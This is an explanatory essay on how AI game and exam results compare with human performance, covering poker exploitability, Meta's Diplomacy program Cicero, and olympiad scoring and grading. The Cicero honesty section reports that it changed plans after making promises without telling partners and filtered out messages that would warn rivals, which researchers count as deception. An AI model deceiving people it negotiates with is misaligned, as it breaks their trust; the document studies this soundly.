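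In January 2017, Sandholm and Noam Brown, another of Claudico's creators, put a new program, Libratus, through a much stronger test than DeepStack's. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe a 20-day match against four specialists. Les and Kim played again, joined by Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they shared another $120,000 according to their results. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind a hand and beat all four individually. If the hands are treated as independent, an equal player would do this well about once in 5,000 matches.

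Libratus had two defences against the unusual bets that had hurt Claudico. Late in a hand, it calculated a fresh response to whatever amount its opponent had bet. Early in a hand it still followed a precomputed strategy and rounded bets to the nearest size, so its developers added a repair that ran overnight:

1. At the end of each day, the program collected the sizes that the four professionals had used most often in the first round of betting.
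2. It compared how common each size was with how far it lay from the nearest size in its strategy, and chose the three most worthwhile gaps. Three was about as many as the computers could fix in 24 hours.
3. It computed a strategy for play after each of those bets.
4. In the morning it added whichever of the new strategies had been calculated accurately enough.

In effect, the four professionals were searching for weaknesses that Libratus could then repair. The repairs were not based on the professionals' own mistakes and would work against any opponent.

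The repairs complicate the evidence because the Pittsburgh professionals faced an opponent that changed every night. Kasparov had complained that IBM's engineers could alter Deep Blue between games. The match shows that Libratus with its repairs was better than four of the best specialists over a long contest, but not how the first day's version would have done if the same four had probed it for 20 days. Still, 120,000 hands is enough to establish a reliable edge of this size, which none of the famous matches in chess or Go did.

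Most people play hold'em at tables of up to six, so Brown and Sandholm next built Pluribus for six-player games. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes two experiments. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not collude, because they did not know who their opponents were.

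Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the first experiment, with a standard error of 25, and 32 in the second, with a standard error of 15. Both figures use AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck, without which 10,000 hands would have been far too few. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was profitable, and both results were significant at the 95% level. On the more common two-sided test, the first result just misses that level, with a probability of about 5.5%. It would then be significant at 90% but not 95%, as was Claudico's defeat, which was called a tie. The evidence for Pluribus is stronger when the experiments are pooled, which puts its winnings about 2.8 standard errors above zero.

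In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown said he would "certainly characterize that as a superhuman performance". The experiments support the claim that Pluribus makes money at a table of professionals. It is harder to say whether it was better than each of them, because a player at a six-person table can profit mainly from the weakest opponents. Brown and Sandholm also could not measure how the 13 professionals compared with one another, since AIVAT does not work for humans. Ferguson's loss of 25, with a standard error of 20, was not statistically significant.

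### Winning is not the same as being hard to beat

All of these results measure average-case strength, which can be a poor guide to exploitability, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose ten people play for a dollar a round, and each throws scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Someone who always throws rock beats them in half the rounds and loses in a quarter, winning an average of 25 cents a round from each person. A player who chooses uniformly at random breaks even against everybody. In a tournament with these ten, the player who always throws rock would finish first, well ahead of the random player.

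But anyone who notices the pattern can throw paper and win a dollar from always-rock every round, while nobody can beat the random player on average. Always-rock's exploitability is therefore a dollar a round, the worst possible, and the random player's is zero. A direct match between them would not show this difference, because the two break even on average.

The random player's strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players take turns in any seat that has an advantage. Two-player poker also has equilibrium strategies, though far more complicated ones, and the two-player programs described above were all designed to approximate one.

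To calculate exploitability, researchers fix the program's strategy and look for the best reply to it. The calculation is short for a simple strategy, such as Lisý and Bowling's example of a player who always calls. The best reply is to wait until all the cards are out, then bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above one half. This happens in half of the hands, and the bettor wins three quarters of those and loses one quarter. With 200 big blinds at stake, the average gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200, or 50 big blinds a hand. For a real program, the calculation has to cover every situation that can arise and work out which cards the program is likely to hold given how it has bet so far.

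### Limit poker: an almost perfect program

Limit poker, where the bets are fixed, has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, few enough for a computer to do the full calculation. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, Cepheus, whose exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

The program learned through self-play, beginning with poor strategies for both sides. On each pass through the game, it calculated, at every decision, how much better each alternative would have done, and it kept a running total of these differences, known as regret. It then chose actions with more regret more often. Bowling and colleagues also reset negative totals to zero, so that the program could return to an action that had looked bad as soon as it proved useful. After 1,579 passes, which took 200 computers 68.5 days, an opponent could gain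 almost nothing by exploiting the program's strategy.

They call the game "essentially solved", and they define this by a lifetime of play. Imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. A hand of limit poker has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. The smallest edge that would put this opponent ahead with 95% confidence is

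1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds

or one thousandth per hand, slightly more than Cepheus's exploitability. So even this opponent would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing a lifetime behind. Cepheus is the poker counterpart of the program that solved draughts, and for practical purposes no human strategy can beat it.

Because Cepheus played almost perfectly, Bowling and colleagues could compare how much each older limit program lost to Cepheus with how much that program would have lost to its worst possible opponent.

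| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2008 | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean, 2010 | 11 | 135 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 8 | 106 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 9 | 37 |

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, yet the right opponent could have won 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it, almost five times the win rate a professional aims for. The 2009 program did better than Polaris against Cepheus, but its exploitability was nearly twice as high. Most of the losses to Cepheus are too small to detect in an ordinary match, because 100,000 hands without duplicate deals leave a margin of error of 31 thousandths.

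### No-limit poker: a lower bound

No-limit poker has more than 10^160 decision points, so nobody can calculate the best reply to a full-scale program. Lisý and Bowling instead built a simple opponent, local best response, which has access to the program's strategy but not its cards. It starts by treating all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it raises the probability of the hands the program would often play that way and lowers the rest. It then estimates the value of each of its own options, assuming that either the program folds at once or neither player bets again, and picks the best one. Local best response is a legal poker strategy, so whatever it wins is a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

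Matches between the three leading programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones against a simple opponent, which won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The programs lost most of this because they grouped similar cards together to save memory, while their opponent knew exactly what it held. The third-placed program was also harder to exploit than the second, so a better tournament result does not guarantee lower exploitability.

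The bound can be far too low, though. One test program treated every hand of cards separately but planned for very few bet sizes. When the simple opponent was restricted to those sizes, it lost more than 400 a hand, even though a full best reply with the same sizes would have won 90. When it could use other bet sizes, it won up to 2,403. The simple opponent also lost at least 350 a hand to DeepStack, but Moravčík and colleagues accept that this does not prove DeepStack flawless. The result is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the gross faults of the earlier programs, but it does not show how much exploitability a better search would find.

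There is no exploitability figure for Libratus in full-scale poker. In a small version of the game, Brown and Sandholm found that exploitability was 1,465 when a program rounded unexpected bets and 119 when it calculated fresh replies to them. That explains why Libratus did not share Claudico's weakness, but 119 is still more than twice a professional's target margin.

People may fail to beat a program even when it is highly exploitable. Local best response could look up the exact probability of every action, while a human has to infer those probabilities from play. The professionals who faced Claudico did find some of its gaps, but they won 92 milli-big-blinds a hand, not thousands. For two-player no-limit, the evidence therefore supports a reliable AI edge over the best specialists, but it does not rule out a human strategy that wins.

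With six players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy does not guarantee against losing. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several players each pick a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Every equilibrium spaces them evenly, but there are infinitely many such equilibria, and players who each follow a different one can end up bunched together. Pluribus therefore has no theoretical guarantee, and Brown and Sandholm rely instead on its steady winnings over 12 days. It kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could track its habits, and they apparently found nothing to exploit. This is useful evidence, but 10,000 hands is a short time to learn a new opponent's play.

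Alvy's Spanish blog post *Una mesa de póker con GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini y Grok* describes a poker tournament among five general-purpose language models. Like always-rock's tournament, it ranks the entrants only against one another, so it cannot show how any of them would do against professionals or against an opponent looking for their weaknesses.

Brown and Sandholm mention that programs beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but that the players later learned to beat the programs. They suggest this happened because the training methods do not guarantee an equilibrium. The attacks on KataGo showed that in Go too, where nobody can compute exploitability, a program can win without being hard to beat.

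## Diplomacy: anonymous league play with negotiation

Diplomacy players need their rivals' help, so the game tests negotiation as well as calculation. In 2022 Meta entered a program named Cicero in an online league without telling the other players that it was a machine. Cicero wrote its own messages in English, and its average score was about twice that of its opponents. Later research suggests that its success came mostly from its moves and much less from its messages.

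### The rules and the scoring

Seven players each command one of the powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, players first negotiate through private messages in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring region, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. When two sides have equal support, usually neither moves, so a player whom nobody helps makes little progress.

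Promises are not binding. Suppose England offers to support a German attack on Sweden, and Germany leaves its own coast lightly defended to make the attack. England can order its fleet against Germany instead, and Germany will find out only when the orders are revealed.

Few games end in an outright win, and with seven players there is no simple record of who beat whom. Researchers therefore use each player's average share of the points. In the system Meta used, a player's share depends on the square of the number of centres held at the end:

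score of player i = C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²)

If the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares add up to 238, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42%, and the second player 64/238, or 27%. An outright winner scores 100%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%. A player's own average also depends on their opponents and on which country they draw, since some countries, such as France, are easier to play than most. Some researchers correct for both with a version of the Elo rating extended to seven players.

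### Programs that played without talking

Meta's earlier programs played a version without conversation, in which players can signal only through their orders. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, which learned to imitate people from about 46,000 online games and then improved on the imitation by searching one turn ahead with the regret method familiar from poker. In 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy, its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2, and it ranked 17th of 901 players.

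Gray and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in SearchBot. The top two finishers at the 2017 world championship played 35 games, always one human against six copies of SearchBot, and their average score was only 5.7%. This result is weaker evidence of worst-case strength than it looks, because six copies of a program can predict one another and the lone human has no natural partner. Training a program to beat SearchBot took too much computation, so the researchers trained one against a faster, weaker imitation, and it scored at least 42% against that imitation. SearchBot itself is probably harder to exploit, but the experiment did not measure how much harder.

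The strongest chess and Go programs learned by playing against themselves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to Diplomacy with a program named DORA. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game its play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. Players who learn only from each other develop their own conventions for cooperating, as a country settles on which side of the road to drive on, and DORA's differed from human ones. Pluribus avoided this problem in six-player poker, perhaps because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

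The remedy was to keep self-play but penalise the program for straying from human habits. In Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the planner looks for the strategy π that maximises

expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

Here τ is the strategy of a model that imitates people, D measures how far π departs from it, and λ sets how much that departure counts. A large λ makes the program imitate people, while a small one makes it mainly maximize its score. Two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, each played 50 games in a tournament with 62 people. Their average scores were 27% and 26%, compared with 13% for DORA. Nobody who played more than two games had a higher average than Diplodocus, but one person averaged 25% over 13 games, and the developers accept that the margins of error are too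 wide to show that it beats the best humans.

### How Cicero worked

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (published in *Science* in 2022), describe how Cicero added conversation to this design. On each turn it went through five steps:

1. A model trained on human games predicted every player's orders from the board and from Cicero's conversations.
2. The planner corrected the predictions, on the assumption that players want to score well but stay close to normal human behaviour.
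3. The planner chose the orders that would do best for Cicero against the corrected predictions.
4. A language model received those orders, together with the orders Cicero would most like the other player to give, out of the ones that player might plausibly choose. It wrote a message to fit both.
5. Filters discarded drafts that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have hurt Cicero's position.

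Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message. The language model had trained on 12.9 million messages from webDiplomacy games.

Cicero's planning step kept it from being misled by false claims of agreement. In one test position, the imitation model gave a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had never agreed to this, but the model switched to an 85% chance of Belgium because it had learned that such thanks usually follow a real agreement. The planner avoids this mistake by also working out what England would gain or lose from the move.

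### Forty games in the league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league, each against six people. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. The opponents' average follows from Cicero's, because the six opponents in each game share the rest of the points. Cicero came fourth of the 46 participants who played more than one game, which is the basis for Meta's statement that it ranked in the top 10%.

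Nine people had higher averages than Cicero. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* concluded that it was not superhuman, since about a tenth of its opponents had beaten it. Six of the nine had played only one game, which is poor evidence of skill, but one had averaged 35% over 11 games. Single-game scores in the Diplodocus tournament had a standard deviation of about 28 points. If league scores varied as much, the standard error would be about 4.5 points for Cicero's average and 8.5 for that player's. Cicero was therefore clearly better than the average entrant, but the league results don't show whether it was stronger than that player.

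The opponents were whoever had joined the league, and 49 of the 82 played only once or twice. Unlike the poker researchers, who invited leading specialists, Meta did not invite world champions to play. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, helped develop Cicero.

The games allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn, which probably helped Cicero. People had little time to notice odd messages, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that longer negotiations would be a harder test. Cicero also used a separate machine for each of its six conversations, while a person has to write to one rival at a time.

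Meta hid Cicero's identity because some players in earlier games without negotiation had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Six players allied against the seventh can ruin even a skilful player's score. But the secrecy meant that the league could measure only Cicero's average-case strength, not how well it would play against people who were targeting it.

### Tactics or persuasion

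*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 games with players recruited from Diplomacy forums who, unlike Cicero's earlier opponents, were told that they would be facing a program. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 games, which the researchers took as a strong sign of superhuman strategy. The count is less impressive because Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. Even so, equal players would produce 20 or more wins for Cicero only about once in a hundred such series. For all seven countries, Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people playing the same country, from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

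Cicero therefore remained strong even when people knew about it and lied to it. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked each player to enter orders before negotiating, and used software to translate the messages into proposed moves. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient's final orders included the proposed move and the original orders had not. They counted a promise as broken if the sender's final orders left out a move the sender had agreed to make.

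| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at changing a human player's mind. The figures don't show whether Cicero's arguments were worse or whether people distrusted a machine. By the end of a game, most players could tell which opponents were programs.

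Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero alone. In each game, four copies were silent and three could send messages, which were either free text, proposed moves only, or random messages from old games. Copies that sent only proposed moves did best, but they gained just 0.2 of a supply centre more than those that sent random messages, with a 95% range of −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, copies playing France gained 2.8 more supply centres than those playing Russia. This is good evidence that Cicero did not need conversation to play well against itself, but copies of one planner can already predict each other, so messages help them less than they would help people.

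Meta's own tests suggest that talking did matter against more human-like opponents. Against six programs that imitated people, Cicero averaged 32.0% and a silent version 13.7%. But a version whose messages were not tied to a plan averaged 35.5%, and one that sent about four times as many messages averaged 50.4%. The imitators responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content. People would presumably have been harder to win over by volume alone.

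The league games suggest more directly that talking with people improved Cicero's coordination a little. Cicero and its partners carried out 2.6 supported moves per game, compared with an estimated 2.1 if it had stuck to the orders it planned before each round of talks. Its human opponents averaged 3.5 per game.

### Whether Cicero was honest

Meta AI's web page on the project presents honesty as one of Cicero's strengths, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". They base this on the fourth step of the design, in which the language model learned to write messages that matched the sender's likely real intentions and, during play, received the orders Cicero actually planned to give.

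Critics concerned with AI safety replied that these methods do not guarantee honesty, and several details of the design support them. Cicero kept recalculating its plans, so a promise could be sincere when sent and false a minute later, and Cicero did not have to tell the other player. Consistency with earlier messages affected the final choice of orders only when moves were of similar value. One filter also blocked messages that would have hurt Cicero's position, such as those warning a rival of an attack.

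In the follow-up games, Cicero broke promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to each other. This evidence is rough, because only about half of the broken promises that the software flagged were real. People nevertheless suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, against 7.1% of messages from other humans. These suspicions were unreliable, since people caught only five of the 45 lies that humans told each other and wrongly suspected about 157 honest messages.

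The two sides also define honesty differently. Meta's developers asked whether a message matched Cicero's plan at the time, and by that standard Cicero was mostly honest. Wongkamjan and colleagues also count an unannounced change of plan as deception, because the other player keeps relying on the promise. By their standard Cicero deceived people, though apparently less often than people deceived each other.

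### Language models since Cicero

Meta built Cicero specifically for Diplomacy. General-purpose language models had trouble with the game at first, and only three of the models tested in *SPIN-Bench* (2025) could finish a minimal one-player version. A few months later, in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) released software that lets any language model play the full game, including the conversation, without special training. The larger models played best. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose moves, and it outperformed Cicero with 1.5% as much data.

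Models have improved greatly since then, so these results probably understate what current ones can do. But none of the three includes a match against strong human players, and Cicero's games are still the main evidence on how a program negotiates with people.

### What a league score shows about a social skill

Cicero's league score shows that players were willing enough to work with it for its tactics to succeed. Meta made the stronger claim that players "often favoured working with CICERO" over other humans, according to the company's blog as quoted in the forum post *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*. In the follow-up, 14% of survey responses agreed with the statement "I enjoy talking with the AIs" and 52% disagreed. But unlike the league players, those players knew they were facing programs.

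A league score doesn't show how much of a player's success came from its moves and how much from its messages. To separate the two, researchers would have to enter the same planner in the same league with and without the ability to write freely. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a small version of this test, 5 to 10 games against people in which Cicero could send only proposed moves, but that would be far too few games in a league like Meta's. With ten games for each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 12.5 points, so only a gap of about 25 points, roughly Cicero's entire average, would stand out from chance. Detecting a gap of five points would take about 250 games with each version.

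## Written examinations: the International Mathematical Olympiad

A score in a written examination depends only on the answers and on whoever marks them, whereas a Diplomacy player's score depends on how six other people behave. The examination that AI companies care about most is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. AI systems fell one point short of gold in 2024 and had full marks by 2026. The contest's own judges marked some of these papers, and the developers arranged the marking of others.

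### How the contest works

Each country sends up to six contestants, all under 20. They sit a paper of four and a half hours on each of two consecutive days, with three problems in each paper. Every problem requires a proof, marked out of 7, so the maximum score is 42. Markers give few points for a promising start.

The British team's scores, listed in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), show how marks are usually distributed across the problems. All six students solved Problems 1 and 4. Problems 3 and 6, the last on each paper, are usually the hardest. One student solved both, and the other five scored at most one point on each. The gold medal cutoff was 29 points, equal to four complete solutions plus one point, and one of the British students won gold with exactly 29.

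The organisers set the medal cutoffs after marking, based on the students' scores. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that 67 of 630 contestants won gold in 2025. A "gold-medal performance" therefore means a score in roughly the top tenth of contestants, which is well short of beating the best human.

### From 28 points to 35

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems on the problems. AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model to guide a program that reasons about geometry by fixed rules, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, marked the results by the contest's criteria. They gave 28 points for four solved problems, and the threshold for a gold medal was 29, according to Scientific American.

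The system that earned that silver-medal score had two advantages that no student gets. People translated the problems into the formal language by hand, and the computation took two to three days. The extra time is the more serious objection, because the translation supplied no ideas, while many students would also score higher with three days to think.

A year later, neither obstacle remained. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the time limit. Each solved five of the six questions and scored 35, the minimum for a gold medal in 2025. According to Dawn (2025), 67 students also scored 35 or more, and five of them had full marks.

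Neither model was on sale. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions before the answers can enter their training data, found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the same problems. Tomorrow's World Today reported that none of them got more than 13 points.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 22-point gap makes the advance in ability look larger than it was, because much of that ability already existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best public model, had solved one of the harder problems when MathArena gave it four attempts and kept the best one. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that supports this, in which Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reached gold level on the 2025 problems with models that were public at the time. They added only a harness, which is software that runs a model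 repeatedly, checks its attempts and picks what to submit.

### What official marking certifies

Google entered the 2025 contest, and the IMO's coordinators marked its proofs. OpenAI, which had not entered, gave its model the problems itself, and three former medallists marked each proof independently. Both models received the same score, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records the difference in grading more than a year later.

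The coordinators certify that a text proves what it should, using an official marking scheme that outside markers lack. They do not certify how the company produced the text. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that the organisers could not confirm how much computing the companies had used or whether people had been involved. On those points, official and unofficial results both depend on the developer's own account.

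The organisers also objected to the timing of the publicity, though this does not affect the scores. They had asked companies to hold their results until 28 July so that the students would get attention first, according to *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. OpenAI announced its results on 19 July, just after the closing ceremony, and said it had spoken to a board member beforehand. Google announced two days later, with permission.

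### Full marks in 2026

At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, seven of the 666 students scored 42. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported that their systems had also scored 42. An AFP story in The Standard reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the papers and had to submit within a set time, and that, according to Xiaohongshu, the rules forbade any human help during the run. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) adds that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest in a family of three. NVIDIA also entered officially and scored 30.

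Other developers tested their models on the problems independently. The test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is the most informative of these because the model had no harness and no tools. It wrote four separate solutions to each problem. Three AI models, two of them Anthropic's, marked all 24 against a scheme drafted by another model, and all three accepted every solution. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

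Opus 5 got full marks on all four of its attempts at the paper, which is better evidence of reliability than a single perfect attempt. A system that got full marks only 47% of the time would do so four times in a row about one time in twenty, so Opus 5 very probably has a higher success rate than that on this paper. The weakness in this evidence is that people read only six of the 24 solutions.

The other runs show how much a score can depend on the harness, the software around the model. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the same six problems in different harnesses. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, averaged 20.7 points in its maker's own coding tool and 32.0 in the AutoFyn harness, which moved the same model from the bronze range to above the gold line. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both. The weaker models failed on Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, and the report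 concludes that the model limits what a harness can add. That limit may be higher than those runs suggest, since *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that a more elaborate harness solved all six problems with Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, on formal versions of the problems and with no partial credit.

| Year | System | Score | Gold line | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Two former gold medallists |
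| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 35 | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | 29 | IMO coordinators |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | IMO coordinators |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | 29 | IMO coordinators |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 29 | Three AI models, with experts marking a quarter |

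### NVIDIA's entry, step by step

NVIDIA's score was the lowest of the 2026 results in the table, but Moshkov and colleagues, who built the system, published its code, its proofs and an account of the computing it used. The system worked entirely in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker or the internet. It used only three versions of one language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first was the general release, and the second was trained on about 415,000 examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs. The third was trained by attempting problems that the general release solved only some of the time.

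For each problem the system went through these steps:

1. Each version wrote 128 proofs. Eight different prompts steered them towards different approaches, such as breaking the problem into smaller results or hunting for counterexamples.
2. The two specially trained versions judged every proof eight times each, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were 1.
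3. If it accepted none, it took the 16 best proofs, attached the criticisms, and had each version write four revisions of each. It judged these 192 new proofs in the same way, and continued for up to eight rounds.
4. All three versions then marked the finalists on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, 16 times each, and the proof with the highest average went to the judges. If the system had accepted nothing, it submitted the best-ranked proof it had.

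If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 384 attempts will include at least one correct proof 98% of the time. But there will be about four correct proofs among 380 wrong ones, and a checker that passes just 1% of wrong proofs would pass about four of those as well, so the task is more to recognise a correct proof than to find one.

The system solved Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5, each within 76 minutes of the start of its paper, and the coordinators gave them full marks. It never reached 16 out of 16 on Problems 3 and 6, where its best-ranked attempts earned one point each, bringing its total to 30. Its marks almost exactly match those of the British student who won gold with 29.

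NVIDIA's run took about 4,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), an average of over 500 chips throughout the nine hours of the contest. It generated 2.3 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The IMO's time limit also limits how much thinking a person can do, but a company with a data centre can do more computation in the same time by using more chips. A fairer comparison than a single student might be several hundred students who each write a proof, mark one another's work and submit the one they rate highest.

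Even so, computing alone added few points. Two thirds of those GPU-hours were used after the submitted proofs were ready and improved nothing before the deadline. In tests on 30 other problems, doubling one version's first-round attempts raised the score from 135 to 139 out of 210, while using the same computing on a differently trained version raised it to 159.

NVIDIA also kept the search running after the deadline. After 8 hours and 25 minutes, and another 890 GPU-hours, it produced a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave this solution 4 points out of 7. Three more points would have brought the total to 33. With more chips, the search might have found that solution before the deadline, since much of each round can run in parallel. The extra time brought no progress on Problem 3.

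### Why the choice of grader matters

When time ran out, NVIDIA's own AI checkers put the total at about 32 points. A second panel, made up of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, marked the work afterwards and also gave it about 32. The coordinators gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where each AI panel gave about four points of partial credit in total and the coordinators gave two.

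AI markers gave NVIDIA 32 points, two more than the official markers did. This small difference matters because the gold threshold was 29, so the official score cleared it by only one point. If NVIDIA had run the problems privately, as OpenAI did in 2025, and relied on AI markers, it would have announced the higher score in good faith.

Moshkov and colleagues suggest that the AI markers share a blind spot. One case from their 30 test problems is more alarming than the two missing points. The system accepted proofs for 25 of the problems, and the outside panel agreed that 23 were perfect and one nearly so. The remaining proof used an invalid symmetry argument, and a simple counterexample showed that its answer was wrong. All three versions of Nemotron gave it full marks eight times out of eight. If each judgment had independently had a 50% chance of being wrong, all 24 would have been wrong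 about once in 17 million cases. The judgments were plainly not independent, so repeated marking by the same models adds much less assurance than the same number of independent judgments would.

NVIDIA's strict rule did help. On a sample of 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult ones, requiring 16 out of 16 let through 1.1% of the wrong proofs, while requiring 14 let through 17%. The strict rule also rejected 81% of the correct proofs. The designers accepted this because a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool, while a wrongly accepted one ends the search. But these rates are measured against the marks of the outside AI panel, which was too generous on Problems 3 and 6.

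Human markers are more reliable than AI models, but they also disagree. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs*, planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts mark each of the 48 results. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. They agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 AI models agreed with them. A different pair of markers could therefore reverse a one-point margin over a medal line. A perfect score from official markers is much safer, because complete proofs should be easier to agree on than these deliberately flawed ones.

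The official marks for Huawei, Xiaohongshu, Google and NVIDIA are the strongest evidence that the proofs were right, followed by OpenAI's 2025 result and the six expert-marked solutions from Opus 5. Scores that rest on AI markers alone are the weakest evidence. Deedy Das, an investor, tried the 2026 problems on four leading systems and posted that all had scored 42. His report is plausible given the other results, but it adds little to them.

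### Physics, chemistry and biology

In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to thirteen olympiads in other sciences. They converted the official papers and marking schemes into a form that models could read, gave the papers to fourteen models, and had an AI judge do most of the marking. They had first checked the judge's marking against that of former medallists, and its total for each paper was within a point of theirs.

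| Theory paper | Maximum | Gold line | Best student | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 2025 | 30 | 23.4 | 29.2 | 29.45 |
| Chemistry 2025 | 60 | 36.6 | 57.1 | 48.95 |
| Biology 2023 | 453 | 354.7 | 395.4 | 431 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model in physics, biology and chemistry. Its lead over the physics winner is a quarter of a point, less than the judge's possible error, so the two effectively tied. Its lead in biology is large, and the marks there come from an answer key, not a judge. The best student was well ahead in chemistry. The models often identified the right reaction but got the product wrong, and they earned only 35% of the marks on questions about the arrangement of atoms in space.

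Two features of the test favoured the models. Zhao and colleagues gave them each problem one part at a time, with the earlier answers still in view, and in all 16 comparisons this produced a higher score than giving the whole problem at once. Most of the models also came out after the 2023 and 2025 papers were public and may have been trained on them. The one clear exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro, released weeks before the 2025 physics and chemistry exams. Human experts gave it 24.1 in physics and 36.71 in chemistry, just above the gold-medal cutoff in both.

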